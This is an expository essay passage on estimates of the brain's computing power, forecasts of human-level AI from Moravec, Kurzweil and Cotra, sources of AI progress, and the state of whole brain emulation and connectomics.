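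Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on the programming assumption that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened there. At one operation per synapse per millisecond, these updates alone require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### How much of the biology matters

In a 2008 roadmap for emulating brains, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing an emulation would need to reproduce the brain at each of several levels of detail.

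| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² |
| Chemistry of the cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, people at a workshop on brain emulation thought the most plausible levels of detail were those requiring 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. People who attend such a workshop are hardly a random sample of neuroscientists. Their favoured levels also differ by a factor of ten million, so the useful question is which details affect what a brain can do. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right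 can leave out the rest.

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, are the most likely source of a large underestimate of the brain's computation. They produce spikes of their own, in one set of recordings five to ten times as often as the cell body, but simple models treat them as wires. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the currents that pass through one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith estimates that running the seven-layer network would take 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

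This is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it has limits. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably make the same predictions. A thing can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't run the supercomputer's programs. As a better test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one cell could do that, most estimates of the brain's capacity would have to rise.

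Dendrites arguably add little computation, because they form a tree in which each branch can combine only the signals on its own twigs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A simple model adds them up and applies one threshold-like step, for about 1,010 operations. If ten branches each handle 100 inputs and apply such a step before passing on the result, the total is 1,120, or 11 per cent more. The increase is this small only if the program updates the branches no more often than the synapses. Recomputing 100 branches every millisecond, while updating synapses only when a spike arrives, could raise the number of operations a hundredfold.

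Other mechanisms in the brain seem to require less computation to model. Some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, do process information. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then change its behaviour. But the human brain has about as many glia as neurons, not ten times as many, as textbooks long claimed. If each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only double. By one estimate, a glial cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which also makes it unlikely that glia do most of the computing.

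Neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of them. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptides. These signals can transform how a circuit behaves, but they are slow, infrequent and imprecise, so Carlsmith expects them to add little computation. He acknowledges that he is partly deferring to neuroscientists, whose view of what matters may reflect what they can measure.

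The estimates could equally be too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the mechanistic method to NVIDIA's V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has 20 billion transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Counting each switch as one operation would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses might overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. This may be because neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to do one job, a redundancy that a digital computer would not need.

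### Limits from energy and communication

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a price for some kinds of computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, because two numbers go in, one comes out, and nobody can recover the originals from the result. If each operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer on the brain's power supply could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers and 10¹⁹ for multiplier circuits like today's.

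These figures would be a ceiling if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, but it need not. In theory, a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. A neuron might also use some physical process that takes little energy but would take thousands of operations to imitate. A figure above 10²¹ is still unlikely, because biology seems to use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. One study in Carlsmith's review found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for only about 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, close to the range Carlsmith got by counting spikes.

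Carlsmith's last method, which he discusses only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a test of how quickly a computer can follow the links of a large random network, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). If each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge, a brain performs 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and the same ratio would give the brain about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason why a brain should share that ratio with machines built mainly for arithmetic. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100 chip and estimated 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

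### Why there is no single figure

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He also warned that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

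Carlsmith compares estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, but nobody can say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to without first explaining what the number is for. A cleverer design might also use fewer bricks.

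"The brain's FLOP/s" could mean the least computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, the amount needed to do them in a brain-like way, or the amount needed by a system that engineers could realistically find and train. Moravec's chart of machines and animals shows how far apart such readings can be. He rates a human brain at 100 million MIPS, but notes that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. The forecast that machines will outperform people depends on the first reading, for which the brain gives only an example of a sufficient amount, not the minimum. Copying a particular brain depends on the second reading, and therefore on much higher estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's table.

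Newer work has not narrowed the range, and much of it relies on Carlsmith. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from his 10¹⁵ and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the ground that brains are unusually efficient, giving about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10¹⁵ unchanged. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. The recent agreement around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ therefore does not come from several independent measurements.

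*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a second estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s based on the brain's storage capacity. The first estimate assumes that each of 86 billion neurons performs 1,000 to 10,000 operations, repeated 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That is the fastest a neuron can fire, so the objection to Kurzweil's figure of 200 applies even more strongly here.

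### From a capacity to a date

If $1,000 buys P₀ operations a second at the start and the doubling time is D years, it will buy a target C after

t = D × log₂(C / P₀)

years. In Moravec's case P₀ is 1 MIPS in 1990 and C is 100 million MIPS, which is 26.6 doublings away. Doubling every year gives 2017, and doubling every 18 months gives 2030. His "2020s" falls between the two.

Predicted dates for full AI depend on the logarithm of the computing power required, so a large error in that estimate shifts them fairly little. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec gave an example in which full AI takes 20 years with ordinary workstations whose price halves every year. Giving ten researchers machines that cost a hundred times as much brings it forward by only six years, if ten people can make all the discoveries in time.

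Errors in C have the same effect. Each factor of ten in C adds or removes 3.3 doublings, so the 10,000-fold range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans 13.3 doublings. These would take about 13 years if computing doubled yearly, as Kurzweil expected, but 33 years at the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for graphics processors. The next table starts from the RTX 5090 graphics card, which offered about 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations a second for $2,000 in January 2025, and gives the year in which the same amount of money would buy enough computing power to meet each target.

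| FLOP/s needed | Doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2035 | 2042 | 2050 |
| 10²¹ | 2048 | 2065 | 2082 |

The price rises of 2026 would push these dates back, but using lower-precision numbers would bring them forward, perhaps by more. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough for synapses, since a synapse seems to store only a few bits. The same gaming card performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so by his preferred estimate it is already nearly fast enough, though it has far too little memory.

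Speed is even less of an obstacle for anyone who can pay more than $2,000. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre can together perform about 3 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. On paper, that matches three brains if each performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, or three million if each performs 10¹⁵. None of these estimates includes training a system, which takes far more computation than running it.

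Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a different calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his book. He expects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. That spending would buy a billion times as much as $1,000 does, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second. He estimates that all living human brains together also perform 10²⁶, assuming 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. But he doesn't call this the singularity, because he thinks human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 should buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and each year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

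A billionfold increase is 30 doublings. To fit them between about 2032 and 2045, price-performance would have to double roughly every five months. At 1.7 years per doubling, they would take 51 years, which puts the singularity in the 2080s even if the 2032 milestone is reached on time. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would move that date by only 3.3 doublings, or about six years, compared with the 30 doublings that come from setting the threshold at a billion.

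AI Impacts finds no good reason for Kurzweil's choice of a billion times human capacity as the threshold. That figure might be an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should already have happened, but Kurzweil doesn't explain why adding as much computing as all human brains have, every year in the 2030s, would not be disruptive enough. He also compares the computing that factories add in a year with the total capacity of existing brains, when he should use the total for machines too. AI Impacts thinks this matters little if machines last only a few years.

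Kurzweil's argument has two further gaps. He points out that machines are more accurate than brains and can run at full capacity all the time, but these advantages alone do not make a machine better overall. He also argues that the software will come quickly because brain scans and databases are improving exponentially, but he does not work out how many years it will take or whether it will be ready when the hardware is.

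## Whether brain research supplies the software

Kurzweil agrees that fast hardware alone would not think. AI Impacts quotes him from *The Singularity Is Near*, where he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means studying it to work out how it does its job. If there is no other source, the date when thinking machines arrive depends on how fast neuroscience advances, and falling chip prices are little help in predicting it.

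### Whether understanding grows as fast as data

Kurzweil says that brain scanners double their resolution in space and time each year, and that the databases of results double too. He expects understanding of the brain to grow exponentially as well, because researchers quickly turn new data into working models. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, he also says that both the quantity and the precision of information about the brain double yearly.

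At least one important measure grew much more slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a few hundred neurons to 100 billion would take about 28 doublings, or two centuries. Optical methods have since exceeded that trend, recording about a million neurons in a mouse by 2021, but they recorded too slowly to separate individual spikes.

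Faster data collection may also just move the bottleneck from getting data to interpreting it. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected molecular biology to improve the tools enough for this to happen.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and of an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this question the centre of their reply to Kurzweil in October 2011. They describe a "complexity brake" in passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, so nobody can extrapolate them like chip prices. Allen and Greaves didn't think a good scan would be enough either. They pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't show an engineer how the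 parts work together in flight.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways software for human-level AI could be developed: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he doesn't measure how far science has to go or how fast it is moving, so calling progress "slow" and the goal "far" doesn't establish a date. Kurzweil's case has the same weakness, because he measures the data on the brain but assumes that understanding will follow.

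In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book. His main answer was that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would fill roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition. Kurzweil put the useful part at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and at about 50 million in his reply to Allen, with half of that for the brain. The genome therefore can't specify every connection. He thinks it specifies processes that start with random wiring and organise themselves into many similar circuits, so someone who understands the circuit need not study every copy. He also says a whole organ can be simpler to model than one of its cells. The pancreas's insulin output, for example, is easier to describe than the chemistry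 of the cells that make it.

The biologist PZ Myers had already objected to the point about repetition in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010). He agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements, but says that each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter. He argues that a brain of identical neurons would not work, and that a copy of Kurzweil's brain would need the original's particular differences, which are not in Kurzweil's genome.

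The genome argument shows that the recipe for a brain is short, but not that it is easy to find or read, since cells carry it out using chemistry that the genome relies on but doesn't describe. A newborn brain also needs years of experience. Kurzweil accepts this and replies that AI systems can learn too. In that case, engineers need a short procedure for learning, which doesn't have to be the brain's.

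Cannon (2011) answered Allen differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. That would be a way to copy brains, but not to extract the principles behind them.

### Two attempts at reverse-engineering

Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a device engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors. Another team had photographed it through a microscope and traced its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record every transistor as the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

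They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not for others. Even a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed carried out just a small step, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to call it a Donkey Kong transistor.

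Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct part in setting it. Average activity across patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products. A statistical test of which parts influence which found some real links but missed others. The most successful method reduced all the activity to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even so, nobody could have worked out from the results how the processor runs a program.

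Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. They used standard methods and recorded only the start of each game, and they think making the chip repeat a single operation would have taught them more. Still, they had perfect data on a system with one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons. The study is good evidence that Kurzweil's yearly doubling of data could continue without understanding growing to match. It also partly supports Cannon, because the traced wiring was enough to run the games, but this worked only because the team already knew how a transistor behaves. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of every neuron and synapse.

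The Human Brain Project was a much larger attempt. Its main advocate, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made the project one of its ten-year "flagships", with a planned budget of about €1 billion. It aimed to bring together the world's data on the brain, simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer, and use the results in medicine and computing. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management. After a mediator's report, the project replaced its leadership and turned towards building shared research tools.

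The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after costing €607 million, Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that year. It produced detailed maps of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS, two brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing for planning epilepsy operations. It did not simulate a whole human brain or produce a leading AI system. The project gave up its original aim early, so its record is better evidence that the field wasn't ready in 2013 than that the aim is impossible. But over the same ten years, AI advanced from labelling photographs to GPT-4 with almost no use of the project's results.

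### What AI took from the brain

The basic unit of a neural network comes from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added weights that change with experience.

Layered vision networks have a similar origin. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found some cells that respond to an edge in one position and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a program that alternated layers of the two cell types. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989.

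With learning from reward, the influence ran both ways. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule based on errors in prediction:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the program raises its estimate. The idea came more from psychologists' experiments on animal learning than from anything known about neurons. Computer scientists were already using the rule when brain research confirmed it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that some dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like δ. They fire more at an unexpected reward and fall quiet when an expected one fails to arrive.

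Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all of today's networks, comes from calculus. It works backwards from an error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. Several people discovered it independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons don't seem to send such signals backwards. Researchers have since suggested ways a brain might approximate the method, but nobody has shown that brains do.

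The transformer, the design behind large language models, owes even less to biology. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 because they wanted good translations and a network that could process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. For each word in a passage, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from each in proportion. These models also learn from far more language than people do. A child may hear around 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion word fragments.

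Brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic", chips are a separate attempt to use ideas from biology. They are still little used in 2026, and the leading models run on GPUs and similar chips. Neuromorphic chips have artificial neurons that communicate in spikes and use power mainly when they send one. Intel's Hala Point (2024) has 1.15 billion such neurons, and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) has over two billion and runs on about 2,000 watts. That is roughly a millionth of a watt per neuron, several thousand times what the brain uses. These machines can be very efficient at sparse jobs, such as processing signals from sensors. But spiking networks are harder to train, because a spike is all or nothing and backpropagation needs quantities that change smoothly.

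Engineers therefore developed today's AI mostly by what Allen called building from scratch, with some early ideas from the brain. His complexity brake may describe neuroscience fairly, but AI engineers avoided it by finding a way to produce software without first understanding intelligence.

### How training produces software nobody wrote

A language model starts with random weights. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The program then compares this with the fragment that actually follows and calculates a loss:

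L = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and 0.9 gives about 0.1. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight w would alter the loss, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode spelling, grammar, facts and ways of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to answers that passed a check.

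Engineers write the training program, which is short compared with the list of numbers it produces. That list has billions of entries or more, and nobody can read it like ordinary code. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that scientists were also trying to reverse-engineer artificial networks, and that the more complex ones were still opaque.

The computing needed for the first stage is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

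operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of fragments. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion fragments, which makes about 3 × 10²³. Kurzweil treated hardware and software as two things that had to arrive separately. With training, more computing and more data buy better software as well.

This strengthens Moravec's claim that AI stalled because its programs had only 1 MIPS. He explained that as computing got cheaper, researchers got smaller machines of their own instead of sharing a big one, so each program had no more power than before. The image classifier AlexNet, which started the present boom in 2012, combined ideas from the 1980s with two gaming GPUs and 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its training required about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken about 15,000 years at 1 MIPS, so nobody in 1985 could have found out that the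 method worked. But AlexNet also needed those photographs and several new techniques, and most AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s used hand-written rules that would still have failed on a faster machine.

### Forecasting from training computation

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used this link between computing and software to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when somebody could afford to train a system to do what a brain does, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when machines could run as fast as a brain.

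She used several biological quantities to estimate how much computation training would need. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years or so, and perhaps training needs a similar number. At the other extreme, she put all the neural computation in the history of evolution at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much data a network with about the brain's capacity would need. She then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to find the year when each amount would become affordable. Her median was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

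Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs barely helps in estimating how much the other needs. He compared the method to predicting thinking machines for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because a brain uses 20 watts. He added that the computing required depends on the algorithm, and an undiscovered algorithm could need far less. He also noted that such forecasts tend to put the date about thirty years away, whenever people make them. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors are more useful as rough bounds than as a way to pick a date.

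Karnofsky's reading seems more defensible. The first training runs to pass 10²⁴ operations, in about 2022, produced models that still failed at many things adults can do, so a lifetime's computing was not enough with the algorithms of the time. But the bounds span 17 orders of magnitude, and any narrower estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. Yudkowsky's objection has held up well on this point.

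### Hardware or algorithms

The most direct recent estimate of that speed comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then fitted

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the gain from more computing and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, since each family shares one training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

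Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so better algorithms and data account for slightly more than half. Growth in training computation accounts for the rest, which can be divided between higher spending and cheaper computing using Epoch AI's growth rates. Because the scale is logarithmic, each share is proportional to the logarithm of its yearly growth factor.

| Source of progress | Yearly factor | Approximate share |
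|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 6 | 53% |
| More spending on training | 3.5 | 37% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.43 | 10% |

By these figures, only about a tenth of recent progress came directly from the falling price of computing, on which Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates.

The shares are very rough. The values of k differed so much across the three families that the yearly gain from algorithms could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. Compounded over the six years since Cotra's report, a sixfold yearly gain would make 10²⁶ operations in 2026 equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ in 2020. With no gain they would be equivalent to 10²⁶, and with a fiftyfold gain to more than 10³⁶. That range covers most of the anchors, so her method can't give a precise date until somebody measures the yearly gain more accurately.

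The formula also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical design that saves 10 per cent in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Such an improvement helps little without big computers, so it makes no sense to credit the gain to the algorithm alone.

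Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran their own experiments on small models. They paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, well below the sixfold estimate. The gap is probably due partly to scale and partly to what they left out, including reinforcement learning and the laboratories' secret methods. They suspect that new designs matter mostly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models would miss.

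Evidence from inside a leading laboratory favours algorithms more strongly. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the loss of Anthropic's models after the first stage of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his view that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022 and 2023. If training compute had grown fivefold each year from there, it would have passed 10²⁷ operations by 2026. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

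Kaplan's figures also show how much can change after the first stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss at predicting text, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Part of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which also uses a lot of computing.

Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. This is hard to show in any table of shares. When a laboratory finds a better algorithm by testing thousands of candidates, the discovery depends largely on computing, yet the formula attributes the whole gain to algorithms. Cheaper hardware has therefore probably contributed more than a tenth, though nobody has published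 figures showing how much more.

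## Copying a brain into a computer

Cannon answered Allen by proposing to copy the brain without first understanding it. Researchers call this whole brain emulation. Someone scans a brain in enough detail to write a program that reproduces its parts and connections, then runs the program. Moravec imagined it as an operation on a conscious patient. With the methods available in 2026, the subject has to die during the procedure, and the largest nervous system anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's.

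### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

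They also define a "minimal brain emulation". In the plainer wording of the report's later web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the model must:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses;
- distinguish between types of cell;
- represent each neuron at least as a single point with its own activity;
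- run on the timescale of spikes, which last about a millisecond.

"Nearly all" means 90 per cent of neurons in the original report and 95 per cent in the web edition. A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate, because how closely it matches the animal is measured separately. The conditions don't include learning, so a model could qualify without being able to form new memories.

### From a living brain to a wiring map

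The first step is to record the brain at work. The most widely used method for large numbers of cells is calcium imaging. Researchers give neurons a molecule that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. They have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The films usually run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to separate individual spikes (single firings of a neuron), and last from minutes to hours while the animal's head is held still. Electrodes detect every spike but record a few thousand neurons at most. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, to find out which cells cause which effects.

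Next they kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, the images would fill about 1 exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (10²¹ bytes each) for a human brain. The web edition of their report halves both figures. A mouse brain measures about 450 cubic millimetres, and each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points at that resolution. The lower figures therefore fit one byte per point, and the higher ones two. By one estimate, all the world's digital storage in 2025 comes to 16 zettabytes. Using the original report's figures, the uncompressed images of one human brain would fill between an eighth and a little over a sixth of that. Compression can shrink such images by a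 factor of up to 128.

Software then lines up the slices, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People have to correct it when it breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Checking the nearby branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. The full cost per finished neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first *C. elegans* map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

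Researchers have so far mapped only samples of mammal brains. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have fully proofread only about 1,700 of those neurons. In a human sample of the same size, they have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 per cent of the whole. Better software could quickly lower the cost of proofreading. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as productive on one set of high-quality images.

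The largest complete map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,700 neurons. The Janelia research campus and Google published it on 3 September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. An earlier map of a female fly covered only the brain. The nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, carries motor signals to the body. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, thinks the new map could matter greatly for simulation because it includes the nerve cord. A model brain can now drive a virtual body through the fly's own motor wiring.

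### From the map to a running model

To turn a map of a brain into a program, researchers give every neuron and synapse an equation and fill in the numbers. The equation for a neuron can be a simple threshold rule, or it can describe the currents through the cell's membrane. A model can also divide the cell into compartments so that its branches can behave differently from its body. If recordings of neural activity exist, researchers adjust the numbers until the model's activity matches them. But quite different numbers can produce the same activity, so a good match does not prove that the numbers are right.

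The model also needs a body, real or virtual, so that what it does affects what it senses next. People who study emulation disagree about how closely this body must match the original. Some expect an emulated person to need a close copy, because motor skills are tuned to particular limbs and hormones affect mood and drives. Others point out that people lose limbs, eyes and organs without losing their memories, so a rough approximation should be enough if the emulation can adapt to it.

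The last step is to compare the model with the animal. In ZAPBench, a program receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a zebrafish larva and is scored on how well it predicts the next thirty seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. In the "embodied Turing test" proposed by Anthony Zador and colleagues, a virtual animal has to cope with new surroundings so much like the real animal that nobody can tell their behavior apart. A good statistical forecaster could pass the first test, and a good robot the second, without reproducing how the brain works, so Zanichelli and colleagues want to combine the tests with experiments that disturb chosen neurons in both the animal and the model. No model will track a living brain exactly, since small errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting deviations no larger than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next.

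### A model of the whole fly brain

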